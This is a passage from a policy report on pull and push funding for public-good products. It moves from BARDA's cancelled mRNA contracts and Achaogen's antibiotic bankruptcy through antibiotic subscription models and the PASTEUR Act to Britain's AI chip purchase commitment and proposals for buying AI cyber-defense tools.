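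Moderna was unusually well placed to find another funder because it had sold Covid-19 vaccines worldwide and its H5 vaccine uses the same technology as its seasonal flu vaccine. A university or small company with a single mRNA project could not expect to find one as easily.

US policy on mRNA vaccines remains unsettled. The FDA at first declined to review Moderna's seasonal flu vaccine in 2026, then agreed to review it, and an advisory panel supported it unanimously in June (Alvarado 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July Sean Kaufman, the president's nominee to lead ASPR, told senators that he supported the cancellations, saying that researchers had not studied the effects of Covid-19 mRNA vaccines enough. CIDRAP's *Why would you repeat the damn lies?* reported that his nomination was unlikely to advance without the support of Senator Bill Cassidy, who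 had criticized him sharply.

The FDA's change of course matters to any firm whose purchase contract pays only after authorization. A government that no longer wants the product can avoid the payment without cancelling the contract, because its regulator can decline to review the application.

### What a supplier receives when the government cancels

The federal government can normally end a contract for its own convenience. Under the standard rules for a fixed-price contract, the supplier receives the agreed price for goods the government has accepted, its costs on unfinished work, a reasonable profit on that work, and the cost of closing down the contract. It does not receive the profit it expected from the rest of the contract. BARDA also uses other transaction agreements, which fall outside those rules, so the parties negotiate the terms.

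The 22 projects in the August 2025 announcement were at very different stages, so their sponsors had very different claims. The last column below is based on the usual rules, but the actual agreements may differ.

| What HHS did | Recipients it named | Usual claim on the government |
|---|---|---|
| Ended the contract | Emory University, Tiba Biotech | Costs so far and the cost of closing down |
| Removed mRNA work from a wider contract | Luminary Labs, ModeX, Seqirus | Costs of the removed work |
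| Rejected a proposal or withdrew the request for one | Pfizer, Sanofi Pasteur, CSL Seqirus, Gritstone | Nothing |
| Restructured a joint project with the Defense Department | AAHI, AstraZeneca, HDT Bio, Moderna and the University of Texas Medical Branch | Depends on the new terms |
| Let a nearly finished contract run | Arcturus, Amplitude | Full payment |

Some of the "nearly $500 million" therefore seems to be money that HHS had never promised. Gritstone had filed for bankruptcy in October 2024, ten months before HHS listed the company's proposal.

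Whether it is enough to refund costs depends on when the government cancels. Without any risk of cancellation, the hypothetical firm needs a promised margin of $1.52 billion on success. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a later government will cancel. That is about the risk over two presidential elections if each brings a 10% chance. The firm now needs a larger promise:

| When the government might cancel | Promise needed if the firm gets nothing | Promise needed if the firm gets its costs back |
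|---|---|---|
| Halfway through development | $1.77 billion | $1.52 billion |
| After the product succeeds, before delivery | $1.90 billion | $1.78 billion |

If the government cancels halfway, the firm has spent $250 million and stops work. Refunding that money is enough, because it leaves the firm no worse off than if it had never started, apart from the lost time. If the government cancels after the product succeeds, a refund of $500 million is not enough, because only one project in four succeeds and the payment for that one also has to cover the cost of the other three.

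In practice the firm may not recover even its costs, because a purchase contract that pays on delivery, like VaxGen's, may not cover research that the firm did at its own expense. To make its promise credible, a buyer could agree to a cancellation fee that rises as the product nears completion, until it equals the promised margin. The government could still cancel, but it would no longer save money by doing so. But a future government with good scientific reasons to stop would also have to pay, so the fee should not be due when the product fails its specification.

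### Whether firms now bid less

There is little direct evidence on whether the cancellations have made firms less willing to work with BARDA. Moderna's chief executive said in May 2025 that the decision "adds uncertainty" and that the company would look for other ways to continue, which it did with funding from CEPI. It is unclear whether Moderna would accept another BARDA contract, or at what price.

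Companies doubted HHS after VaxGen's failure, and the pneumococcal vaccine suppliers wanted firmer guarantees, which gives some reason to expect an effect. But companies always have a reason to ask for better terms, and their statements to an evaluator are weaker evidence than their actions.

A researcher could test whether the damage has spread beyond mRNA by comparing bids for other products, such as antitoxins or burn treatments, before and after May 2025. This would be a better test than counting mRNA proposals, which BARDA has stopped accepting. If fewer firms bid, or if they demanded higher prices and larger payments before delivery, that would suggest the damage had spread. The researcher would have to allow for BARDA's tight budget, which could discourage bidders on its own.

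A firm might also conclude that the risk is confined to mRNA. Kennedy's hostility to the technology was well known, and nobody in the administration has shown similar hostility to anthrax vaccine. But the Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) notes that President Trump had once called mRNA vaccines a "modern-day miracle." Trump was president both when the government ordered the Covid-19 vaccines and when it cancelled the projects, so a company could not have predicted the change by guessing which party would win the next election.

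A vote in Congress does not guarantee payment either. In June 2026 the State Department was still withholding $600 million that Congress had appropriated for Gavi, after Kennedy objected to Gavi's use of vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told lawmakers that his department would "re-engage" with Gavi to resolve the dispute, according to CIDRAP's *Quick takes*. Vaccine makers that rely on Gavi's orders therefore face some of the same political risk as BARDA's contractors, even though they have no contract with the US government.

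## Antibiotics: development money without buyers, and subscription payments

Doctors try to save a new antibiotic for patients whom older drugs cannot cure, because every use gives bacteria another chance to evolve resistance. This practice, known as stewardship, keeps the drug effective for longer but leaves its developer with few sales. The developer also has to compete with cheap generic drugs, whereas a company with a new cancer drug can charge a high price and sell to every eligible patient.

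Unlike anthrax or smallpox, resistant infections are common, with more than 2.8 million cases and over 35,000 deaths a year in the United States, according to *The PASTEUR Act* (2026), a summary by Senator Michael Bennet's office of a bill to pay for new antibiotics. But an older drug still works for most patients. Kevin Outterson, a law professor who has run CARB-X, a nonprofit funder of antibiotic research, described the effect on drug companies in One Health Trust's *New antibiotics are urgently needed but economics stand in the way* (2022): "Antibiotic stewardship is a good thing, but devastating for the company developing it."

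### Achaogen and plazomicin

Achaogen, a small Californian company, developed the antibiotic plazomicin. Its main target was carbapenem-resistant Enterobacterales (CRE), gut bacteria that survive even the carbapenems, which doctors usually save for serious infections. Wells, Nguyen and Harbarth, in *Novel insights from financial analysis of the failure to commercialise plazomicin*, traced the company's funding through its public filings. Achaogen raised $770 million over 15 years, 71% from investors, 26% from public agencies and 3% from charities. US agencies interested in biodefense gave it $106 million before 2014. BARDA then signed a contract worth $124.4 million, according to One Health Trust, and paid $96 million of it from 2014 to 2018.

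The FDA approved plazomicin in June 2018, but for a narrower use than Achaogen had planned. The company had struggled to enroll enough patients with CRE infections, and the FDA judged the trial too small to support approval for those infections.

| | Expected in 2014 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Approved use | Severe CRE infections, including pneumonia and bloodstream infections | Complicated urinary tract infections in adults with few or no alternatives |
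| Price per day | $1,300 | $945 in 2019 |
| US sales after approval | $63 million | $0.8 million in the first six months |

The price was about a quarter lower than the 2014 estimate, but the main problem was too few patients. At five days of treatment each, the forecast implied almost 10,000 patients, while actual sales were enough for about 160. Hospitals take months to review a new drug before they stock it, so sales of any hospital drug start slowly, but Achaogen did not have the money to wait.

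In 2018 Achaogen spent $103 million on research and development, including late trials and manufacturing, and $71 million on administration and a sales force. Its cash fell from $145 million to $31 million over the year. In December its bank, worried about its loan to the company, blocked access to $25 million of that cash. The company raised $13.6 million in February 2019, enough for roughly another quarter. On April 15, ten months after the approval, Achaogen (2019) announced that it had filed for bankruptcy and would look for a buyer.

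The Indian company Cipla bought the rights to plazomicin outside China for $4.65 million, plus possible royalties. A Chinese company paid $4.5 million for the rights in China. Cipla later dropped its application to sell the drug in Europe because it saw no commercial prospects there. In early 2024 American hospitals could still order plazomicin, but only through specialty distributors.

### Why hospitals bought so little

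Stewardship was only one of the obstacles. Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, pays hospitals a fixed sum for each admission, which has to cover antibiotics. Plazomicin cost $945 a day, compared with $56 for colistin, an old drug for the same kind of bacteria. Plazomicin can also damage the kidneys and hearing, so laboratories have to monitor its level in the blood. They also lacked an automated test to show which infections it would treat.

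Some observers concluded that the market had valued plazomicin correctly, because Achaogen had never shown that it was much better than existing drugs. Sales of rival drugs give this view some support, since they suggest that hospitals will buy some new antibiotics. From February 2018 through January 2019, ceftazidime-avibactam sold an estimated $92.7 million and meropenem-vaborbactam $7.9 million, according to CIDRAP's *Papers highlight challenges, solutions in developing antibiotics*. However, ceftazidime-avibactam had been on the market since 2015.

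But doctors underused the better drugs too. Researchers found that doctors chose one of three new CRE drugs in only 35% of the cases where they might have been expected to use one instead of older polymyxins such as colistin. Weak drugs alone also can't easily explain why most small companies that have won FDA approval for an antibiotic since 2010 have gone bankrupt or been sold at a loss.

### What development money could not fix

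Achaogen finished its drug with help from public money but then had almost no buyers, whereas VaxGen had a buyer for its anthrax vaccine but too little money to finish it.

Under the investment condition, more push funding would not have saved Achaogen. A grant reduces the development cost a firm has to recover, and expert help may raise its chance of success, but neither changes the margin the firm earns once the drug is on sale. Achaogen's margin was negative. Wells and colleagues estimate that by 2019 the company was spending more than $60 million a year on operating expenses alone. Even if BARDA had paid for every trial, Achaogen would have lost money each year it kept the drug on the market.

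Approval added costs. The FDA required more studies, including two in children, and five years of monitoring for resistance. An Achaogen executive later put the cost of the studies, the monitoring and a laboratory test at $35 million. Contracts to manufacture the drug would have cost another $43 million from 2020 to 2024.

Two months before the bankruptcy, a coalition that included the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Infectious Diseases Society of America had asked Congress for pull incentives to accompany the grants, according to CIDRAP's *Achaogen bankruptcy raises worry over antibiotic pipeline* (2019). Other antibiotic companies, including Melinta and Aradigm, also went bankrupt, and investors became more reluctant to fund the rest.

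A single large payment on approval would have helped, but Wells and colleagues doubt that it would have been enough, because a new antibiotic can take ten years to become established. A company could save the payment and spend it gradually, but it would have little reason to keep supplying an unprofitable drug once it had the money, and its creditors might take the money first.

### England's subscription

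In 2019 the British government promised to test a different way of paying for antibiotics. The National Health Service (NHS) in England would pay a company a fixed yearly fee for access to an antibiotic, and the fee would be the same whether doctors prescribed the drug widely or held it back.

The pilot covered two drugs: ceftazidime-avibactam, from Pfizer, and cefiderocol, from the Japanese company Shionogi. NICE, the body that judges which treatments are worth their cost to the NHS, assessed both. Its guidance came out in April 2022 and informed the fee negotiations, as NICE's *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK* explains. The contracts began that July. NHS England limited spending to £10 million a year for each drug.

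About 1,700 patients a year were eligible for the two drugs, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *First two antimicrobial drugs funded by NHS subscription payment scheme*. If the NHS paid the maximum, it spent about £11,800 per eligible patient. That would be a high price for antibiotics, but the NHS was also paying for certainty that the drugs would be available if resistant infections became more common.

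For the permanent version, NHS England replaced the full assessment with a points score and opened the scheme to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* sets out the rules. A drug must work against bacteria on WHO's priority list, and regulators must have approved it recently or be likely to do so soon. A panel of experts convened by NICE then scores it against published criteria. One criterion in the draft version, NHS England's *Antimicrobial Products Subscription Model*, is whether the drug reduces hospital admissions or the length of stays. The score determines the fee, shown here for England alone:

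| Share of maximum score | Band | Yearly fee | Most the company could receive over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | Breakthrough | £20 million | £300 million |
| 70–79% | Critical | £15 million | £225 million |
| 60–69% | Priority | £10 million | £150 million |
| 50–59% | Important | £5 million | £75 million |
| Below 50% | No contract | None | None |

In return, the company must guarantee supply, meet environmental standards for its factories, and stop paying its sales staff according to how much of the antibiotic they sell. Part of the fee depends on the company's performance on supply, stewardship and monitoring of resistance, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*. The budget is £100 million a year, which at England's rates would pay for five drugs in the top band or twenty in the bottom one.

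A company cannot count on receiving the full 15-year totals. The NHS commits to three years at first and can then extend the contract by up to three years at a time. It can also move a drug to a different band or end the contract if the drug becomes less valuable. This protects taxpayers, but a company deciding whether to begin a ten-year research program can count on at most £60 million, and only if its drug scores in the top band.

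The scheme is also late. NHS England expected selection to take six to eight months. It invited bids in August 2024, and its tender notice gave April 1, 2026 as the starting date. In June 2026 a health minister, Sharon Hodgson, told Parliament that the awards were likely in November and that contracts would begin in the first quarter of 2027 (Parallel Parliament, *Antimicrobials*, 2026). A government progress report on December 4 also gave 2027 as the start (Marshall, *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027*, 2026). The first payment would come about two and a half years after the tender, while Achaogen survived for only ten months after its drug was approved.

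### One drug, two kinds of payment

Governments have bought cefiderocol both by subscription and for a stockpile. England's first subscription contract with Shionogi ran from July 2022 to June 2025, according to NHS England's *Provision of a New Antimicrobial to the NHS in England* (2022). The United States bought a stock of the drug through BioShield in August 2026.

| | England's subscription | BioShield's order |
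|---|---|---|
| Cost | Up to £30 million over three years (about $39 million at $1.30 to the pound) | $36.9 million |
| What the government receives | Access for eligible patients | A fixed quantity of the drug |
| If few people need it | The fee stays the same | Doses may expire |
| If many people need it | The fee stays the same and the company has to meet the demand | The stock runs out and BARDA has to order more |

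The two governments spent similar sums but bought different things. If BARDA paid about $1,000 per day of treatment, close to the 2019 price of comparable antibiotics, its order would cover roughly 3,700 ten-day courses. England's payments covered every eligible patient for three years, but it kept no reserve of its own.

Each arrangement suits a different danger. Resistance spreads gradually, so a supplier has time to increase production and a government can rely on a promise of supply. A deliberate release of plague bacteria could make thousands of people ill within days, and only doses already in the country would help them. BARDA wants cefiderocol partly to prepare for such an attack. Its contract with Shionogi, signed in April 2026 and worth up to $482 million, pays for studies of the drug against plague and melioidosis, another bacterial disease, according to CIDRAP. It also covers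 a US manufacturing site and research in children with pneumonia.

The BioShield order does little about the problem that ruined Achaogen. American hospitals still pay for cefiderocol by the dose, so Shionogi earns more when doctors use more of it. Shionogi is also a large company with other products, so it could probably keep supplying the drug without the order.

### The PASTEUR Act

Supporters have proposed an American subscription in Congress since 2020, in a bill called the PASTEUR Act. The bill had never reached a floor vote when House members reintroduced it in February 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development*. Senators introduced their version, U.S. Congress' *Pioneering Antimicrobial Subscriptions To End Upsurging Resistance Act of 2026* (2026), on June 23, and it went to the Senate health committee.

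The House text of the *PASTEUR Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would provide $6 billion for contracts worth $75 million to $300 million a year. A contract would last ten years, or until a generic copy went on sale. HHS would score each drug on its benefit to patients, novelty and value to public health. The company would have to keep enough of the drug available.

The payment would fall by the amount the company earned from US sales. With a $100 million contract and $30 million of sales, for example, HHS would pay the company $70 million. The company would still receive $100 million in total if it sold nothing, so it would have no reason to push sales unless they could exceed the value of the contract. It would do slightly better by selling less, because each dose costs money to make, so the contract has to require it to supply enough.

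The bill would help the company survive, but hospitals would still have to buy the drug by the dose, so they would keep their incentive to choose colistin at $56 a day.

The terms would have suited a company in Achaogen's position. HHS would have 90 days to review an application and would have to start paying within 180 days of approving the contract. If Achaogen had applied as soon as the FDA approved plazomicin, the first payment would have arrived by about the end of March 2019, two weeks before the company filed for bankruptcy. Even the minimum of $75 million a year would have covered its operating expenses, and a bank would probably have lent against such a contract. This assumes that HHS had already written its scoring rules and plazomicin scored high enough.

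Up to 6.5% of the $6 billion could go to stewardship programs and data collection, leaving at least $5.6 billion for contracts. That would cover only seven ten-year contracts at the minimum value, or one at the maximum and most of a second. Drugs with substantial sales would need smaller payments, so the actual number would be higher. The money would stay available until HHS spent it, whereas the original BioShield fund expired after ten years. A later Congress could still take back any money HHS had not yet committed, as Congress did with BioShield.

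### What BARDA pays for now

BARDA still funds antibiotics and antifungals mainly during development. *Scynexis bags $214M BARDA contract for antifungal development* (Russo, 2026) reported that BARDA awarded Scynexis $214 million in September 2026 to develop a treatment for invasive fungal infections. That is almost three-quarters more than Achaogen's BARDA contract. An antifungal that doctors reserve for the sickest patients could sell as slowly as plazomicin.

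| Arrangement | Pays for development | Pays for the finished drug | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA and Achaogen | Yes | No | Company bankrupt in 2019 |
| BARDA and Scynexis | Yes | No | Awarded September 2026 |
| BARDA and Shionogi | Yes | Yes, for a stockpile | First order August 2026 |
| UK subscription | No | Yes, for access | New contracts due in 2027 |
| PASTEUR Act | No | Yes, for access | Bills introduced in February and June 2026 |

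### Objections to subscriptions

#### Cost

The British scheme's £100 million a year is large compared with the roughly £560 million the government spent on resistance over the four years to 2024. The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a report by members of Parliament, praised the subscription model but found very little progress in reducing resistant infections in people. It pointed to too little use of diagnostic tests and to hospital buildings in such poor condition that staff struggle to clean them. Money for tests or repairs could prevent infections now, whereas a subscription mostly insures against worse resistance later.

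Senator Michael Bennet's office answers the cost objection with a Center for Global Development estimate that spending $63 billion a year worldwide on antibiotic research and access would bring $1.7 trillion in yearly benefits. But this is the average return on a program about a hundred times larger than the PASTEUR Act, and that program also includes getting existing drugs to people who lack them. A better argument is that the bill would cost about $600 million a year over ten years, while treating the most common multidrug-resistant hospital infections costs the United States more than $4.6 billion a year. New drugs would not eliminate that cost, but they would also save some of the people who now die from these infections.

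#### Paying for modest drugs

A fixed fee could reward a company for a drug that hardly improves on existing ones. The minimum PASTEUR contract would pay $750 million over ten years, about as much as Achaogen raised in total. The lowest fee on the English scale is £50 million over the same period. The minimum score therefore matters a great deal, and the PASTEUR bill leaves HHS to set it. Some of the criteria, such as American manufacturing and easier storage, could lift a medically weak drug above that minimum.

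In the bill's favor, it requires a drug to address an unmet medical need and gives fewer points to the second and third drugs for the same infection. A modest drug may become essential if bacteria become resistant to the better ones. That possibility justifies paying something for plazomicin, but not $75 million a year. England's scale handles modest drugs better because its lowest payment band is low and drugs can be moved between bands.

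#### One country paying for the world

An antibiotic developed because of one government's subscription can benefit patients everywhere, so each government has an incentive to let others pay. England's fees are too small to support a new drug on their own. The hypothetical firm in earlier sections needs a margin of $2 billion if its drug succeeds, or $200 million a year for ten years. Operating expenses like Achaogen's, at $60 million a year, would bring the total to $260 million a year. England's top annual fee of £20 million, about $26 million, is a tenth of that. If push funding covered half of the firm's development cost, the total would fall to $160 million a year, about six times England's fee.

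The most generous PASTEUR contract would pay the whole amount, and Americans would then pay most of the cost. Adjusted for population, which is about six times larger in the United States than in England, the bill's fees are roughly twice England's at both the top and the bottom of the scale. The bill directs HHS to encourage other governments to offer similar contracts but cannot require them to.

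Sweden, Japan and Canada have also launched or proposed pull payments for antibiotics. On November 25, 2026, the European Union adopted a reform of its drug laws that includes a voluntary subscription model, according to the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted*. German researchers are now pressing their government to use the model.

A subscription also requires the company to keep the drug on sale in the subscribing country, a guarantee that other countries lack. After Cipla gave up its European application, patients in Europe could get plazomicin only by special arrangement, although American taxpayers had helped develop it. Guaranteed access at home may justify a fee as small as England's, even if the fee does little to encourage new research.

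#### Public ownership instead

Some researchers object more generally that subscriptions use public money to prop up a business model that has already failed. A government could instead buy the rights to a useful antibiotic and pay a manufacturer to produce it. The rights to plazomicin cost less than $10 million in total, after public agencies had contributed about $200 million to Achaogen. The price was low partly because the buyer took on the cost of making and monitoring the drug, so a government owner would still have to pay most of the yearly costs. But public ownership would at least have kept the drug from passing to companies that had little interest in selling it widely.

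### Paying for a defense to be ready

The same reasoning applies to any defense that is most successful when nobody needs it. If the buyer pays for each use, the seller earns nothing in quiet years, earns the most when things go wrong, and has a reason to encourage unnecessary use. A yearly fee for readiness removes these problems, which is why towns pay fire crews by the year.

A readiness fee can also make the supplier responsible for replacing expired doses. The US government bought smallpox vaccine outright, so when the doses expired, the government had to decide whether to buy more. If it had paid a yearly fee for 3.5 million usable doses, the supplier would have lost income as soon as the stock fell below that number. The fee would have had to cover replacement doses, but the shortage would have become obvious long before mpox arrived in 2022.

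The buyer needs a way to check that the defense would work. Doctors treat some patients with an antibiotic every year and would notice if it stopped curing them or if deliveries failed. A smallpox drug has no patients, so a company could collect its fee for decades without anyone discovering a problem. The buyer would have to test samples, place surprise orders and make part of the fee depend on the results.

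## Purchase commitments for AI: Britain's chip order and proposals for defense

The British government, which is setting up subscriptions for antibiotics, has also promised to buy AI hardware in advance. In November 2025 ministers offered up to £100 million for AI chips for public supercomputers, provided the chips first met a high performance benchmark. They modeled the promise on the government's purchases of Covid-19 vaccines, according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, a news story from that month. The chips are not defenses against a threat, but the commitment shows how a government turns such a promise into contracts in AI. Several writers have suggested buying AI-enabled defenses in a similar way.

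### From a promise to three contracts

The government wanted inference chips, which run trained AI models. Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which use a lot of power, and a few large companies dominate the market. Several British startups are designing more specialized chips. Lumai's, for example, calculate with light instead of electrons.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Ministers promise up to £100 million, "subject to due diligence" |
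| June 8, 2026 | The government raises the sum to £150 million and expects to award it that summer |
| July 2026 | It asks which organizations could house the new supercomputer |
| December 6, 2026 | It announces contracts worth £146.8 million |
| Early 2028 | The chips should go into service |

In a November 2025 letter published by UK Parliament (2025), the minister said the government would buy the chips once companies reached the benchmark, which is a form of pull funding. In June 2026 the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* described an advance market commitment (AMC) as based on "pre-agreed technical specifications", but the only standard it gave for the chips was a relative one, that they outperform the best hardware available.

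That standard leaves open how and when to compare the chips. One chip may answer faster than a GPU but cost more per answer, and another may save electricity but run fewer kinds of model. The best available hardware also keeps improving. If the government compares the new chips with the GPUs of 2026, it may install machines in 2028 that are already outdated. If it compares them with the best GPUs available on delivery, a startup could meet its own targets and still fail because Nvidia, the leading GPU maker, had released something better. VaxGen had a similar problem when the FDA's expectations rose after the company signed its contract. The government has published no numerical benchmark that would show which side carries this risk.

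Chips are much easier to test than vaccines, because an engineer can run the same AI model on two machines and compare their speed and power use. The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), adds at least £20 million to a laboratory that tests new chips on realistic work. The laboratory already had £50 million from ARIA, a government research agency.

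The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) announced Fractile, OLIX and Lumai as the winners but did not name the losing bidders. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) reported that officials gave no breakdown by company, no delivery timetable and no explanation of why the total was £3.2 million below the budget.

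These contracts look more like three advance purchase agreements than the pneumococcal vaccine commitment, which reserved money for suppliers who qualified later. The British government has committed 98% of its £150 million to three companies. A startup whose chip is ready in 2027 will have to compete for a separate £250 million set aside for more specialized chips.

The government also has to be ready to receive what it has ordered. The chips will go into a £750 million supercomputer, and the first phase needs up to 10 megawatts of power by early 2028, according to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026). In July, officials were still asking universities and other research organizations whether they could house it. In 2022, finished smallpox vaccine sat in Denmark because the FDA had not inspected the plant that filled the vials. Finished chips could likewise sit in a warehouse if no site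 is ready, and they would lose value faster than the vaccine did as newer chips came out.

### A product with other customers

Most of the medical products in earlier sections had few buyers or none, but AI chips have many. The British government estimates that the global market will reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s, and that a 5% share would bring the country $50 billion in revenue. The government's order, worth about $190 million at $1.30 to the pound, is less than half a percent of that $50 billion.

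The hypothetical firm in earlier sections spends $500 million for a 25% chance of success. If it made AI chips and a successful design would earn it $3 billion from private customers, the project would be worth $750 million, so the firm would go ahead without any government order. A third of the British contracts comes to about £49 million, or $64 million. Even if all of that were profit, a 25% chance of earning it would add only $16 million to the project's value.

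The order may be worth more as a demonstration than as a sale. DSIT argues that many companies will struggle to get past the prototype stage without a credible first customer. If having its chips in a national supercomputer raised the firm's chance of success from 25% to 27%, the project would gain $60 million, almost four times as much as from the order itself. A maker of cybersecurity tools might benefit in the same way, because a hospital may trust a tool that the government already uses. The maker of an anthrax vaccine would benefit less, because it has hardly any other customers to persuade.

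It is hard to tell whether the commitment changed what the companies did. When ministers made the promise, they described it as help for startups that "currently struggle to get off the ground without investment," according to Parallel Parliament. By June 2026, six months before the award, Fractile and OLIX had raised more than £320 million between them, including £165 million that Fractile announced in May. This suggests that investors did not need a signed government order, though the promise may have encouraged some who invested after it was made. A better test would compare these companies with similar chip startups in countries that made no such promise.

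The government's main aim was to build a domestic industry. Stan (2026), in *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms*, described the purchases as a way to stop the companies from leaving for the United States. The December announcement opened with the 450 jobs that the contracts should create. Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* had pointed out in June that nothing guaranteed the money would go to British companies, but all three winners are British, and DSIT had listed them among the country's leading chip companies in its June plan. They may have made the best bids, but outsiders cannot check this without the benchmark and the losing bids.

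The state also owns shares in two of its suppliers. Its Sovereign AI fund invested in OLIX in a funding round announced in August 2026, and in Fractile in November, a few weeks before the award. These stakes give the government a reason to accept a mediocre chip, because rejecting it would lower the value of its own investment. But the government recovers part of any overpayment if the shares rise, and it has less reason to force the price down later (the hold-up problem).

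A buyer of defenses should be cautious about using the same order to support domestic jobs and companies. An order for chips can meet its jobs target even if the chips turn out to be ordinary. If a government limited an order for cyber defenses to domestic companies, it might exclude the tool that worked best.

The chip order could also have supported a defense directly. DSIT's plan says government buyers can set expectations for security as well as performance. It praises CHERI, a British technology that builds protection against memory errors into the processor and can eliminate classes of software vulnerability. But the government's description of the chip commitment mentions only performance. DSIT is supporting hardware security mainly through an £18 million research program, which is push funding. A security requirement would have given companies a customer for such protection, although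 it might have left fewer bidders.

### Proposals for cyber defense

#### Buying tools that pass a test

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) makes the most direct proposal to buy AI-enabled defenses in advance. Its title refers to Project Glasswing, through which the AI company Anthropic gave a small group of organizations early access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that early access helps large technology companies but does little for hospitals, water utilities and ports. These organizations run old systems, cannot pay enough to attract security experts and buy too little to interest most vendors.

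They recommend an "Operation Warp Speed for cyber defense." Governments would first decide which defenders need help most. They would then help turn AI models into tools that those defenders can use, and send engineers to install them. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest two ways to pay for the tools:

- **Push:** Governments could fund development directly. Their example is UPGRADE, a US program that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch vulnerabilities in hospital systems. One of its teams is building a detailed computer model of a hospital's systems, where researchers can test tools without endangering patients.
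- **Pull:** Governments could commit to buying and using tools that meet defined performance thresholds on their own networks. This would create demand "in a market that does not yet exist."

The second idea is basically an AMC, but it covers only the government's own networks. A tool that protects a ministry's email and laptops may be useless for the pumps at a water plant. A company seeking the order would build for the government, and hospitals would benefit only if the same tool happened to suit them. Ee and Kraprayoon rely on the visiting engineers to close this gap. A commitment that paid when hospitals and utilities adopted a tool would address it more directly, because the supplier would have to meet their needs.

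Ee has coordinated cyber policy for the government of Singapore, and Kraprayoon is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Neither appears to be selling a product. They make a detailed case for helping neglected defenders, but they cover the purchase commitment in two sentences and suggest no budget, threshold, price or contract length. The comparison with Warp Speed is also generous, since that program had billions of dollars and bought vaccines that regulators already knew how to evaluate.

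Purchasing can also take too long. Ee and Kraprayoon say that openly available models have tended to trail the best ones by about eight months, so attackers may soon have the abilities that defenders are getting first. The British government signed its chip contracts just over a year after making its promise, and the chips will not be in use until 2028. Software needs no factory, so suppliers of security tools could deliver much sooner after signing. But a government that spent a year choosing the tools would use up the defenders' head start before any were installed.

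#### Direct funding for repairs

IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025), a proposal by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, contains much more detail about money. IFP, the Institute for Progress, is an American think tank. The proposal asks the US government, donors and industry for $2.4 billion over three years, nearly all of it as push funding:

| Purpose | Amount | Type of funding |
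|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing flaws in open-source software | $100 million in 2025, $300 million in 2026, $1 billion in 2027 | Push |
| Grants to companies and nonprofits building AI tools for defenders | $1 billion | Push |
| Free or cheap AI from the leading AI companies, in addition to the $2.4 billion | At least $1 billion a year for five years | Partly pull |

Push funding suits open-source software well. Anyone can use the code for free, so donors have no price to top up and no customer orders to tie payments to. Each user also has a reason to leave repairs to somebody else, just as some people rely on others to get vaccinated. Maintainers are often short of money and could not work for years in the hope of being paid at the end.

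The donated AI works more like an advance market commitment (AMC). Under the proposal, any accredited tool that defenders were actively using would qualify for it, including tools from companies that had received no grant. A supplier would therefore gain more as more hospitals and power plants used its product. However, accreditation would be deliberately light, and the proposal sets no performance threshold. The donation would cost AI companies much less than the stated $1 billion a year, since they sell access to their models at a profit.

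The sums are adjustable, according to the proposal, which does not estimate how many attacks the money would prevent. The plan would cost an average of $800 million a year, while cyber incidents cost American health care more than $15 billion in 2023. By a rough calculation, preventing about 5% of those health care losses would cover the cost, before counting any benefit to banks or power companies. That seems achievable if the tools work, but it depends on hospitals installing the repairs, and by the proposal's figures they take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment.

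The speed of the increase is a greater concern. The main existing open-source security program that the proposal wants to expand had received only a few million dollars, and it would be part of an effort spending $1 billion in 2027. Grant-makers would have to find many good projects very quickly. With pull funding, the money would stay unspent until somebody delivered a working tool.

### Commitments from donors

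Writers on philanthropy have become interested in AMCs because AI companies have made some donors extremely rich. Pathways AI's 2026 essay *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* explores how the foundation linked to OpenAI could usefully spend billions. One of its suggestions is an AMC for "categories of AI-driven research advances," for example in the biosciences. The essay grew out of an entry for a blog prize and describes itself as an exploration of ideas, not a considered recommendation. It covers the AMC in one paragraph and doesn't specify a product, price or buyer.

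Products discovered by AI also seem to be the wrong category to pay for. A patient with a resistant infection does not care whether AI helped discover the antibiotic. A donor that paid only for these products would have to decide how much of the work AI had done, and it might have to turn away a better drug that chemists had found in the usual way. A donor that wants new antibiotics or vaccines can specify what they must do and let companies choose their own methods.

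Another proposal is an AMC for AI safety tools. Donors would top up the price when AI companies used a product that met a published specification, such as software for examining a model's internals or an independent service for auditing models. This is also pull funding, and it follows the pneumococcal commitment closely. But nobody has written the specification, and Clancy and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet.

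An AI company that chooses its own auditor may prefer a lenient one, since a strict audit could delay a product. Its willingness to pay for an audit would then be poor evidence of the audit's quality, so a copayment would not screen out useless audits as it can screen out useless vaccines. The donor would need someone else to judge the audits, for example by planting known faults in a model and checking whether the auditors found them.

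### Who could pay

#### The OpenAI Foundation

The largest pledge so far comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which expects to spend $25 billion on AI resilience and life sciences "in the years ahead," according to *Resilience in the age of AI* by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. The foundation has not said how it will divide the money between the two areas. It expects to spend more than $1 billion across all its programs in the next year, and it was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants when Zaremba wrote.

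The foundation's priorities overlap with the defenses in these proposals. In biology, it wants protection that works against any pathogen, including air cleaning, protective equipment and medical countermeasures. In cybersecurity, it plans to focus on organizations with less money that would struggle to set up AI defenses quickly. Zaremba describes the resilience money as grants and does not mention a purchase commitment.

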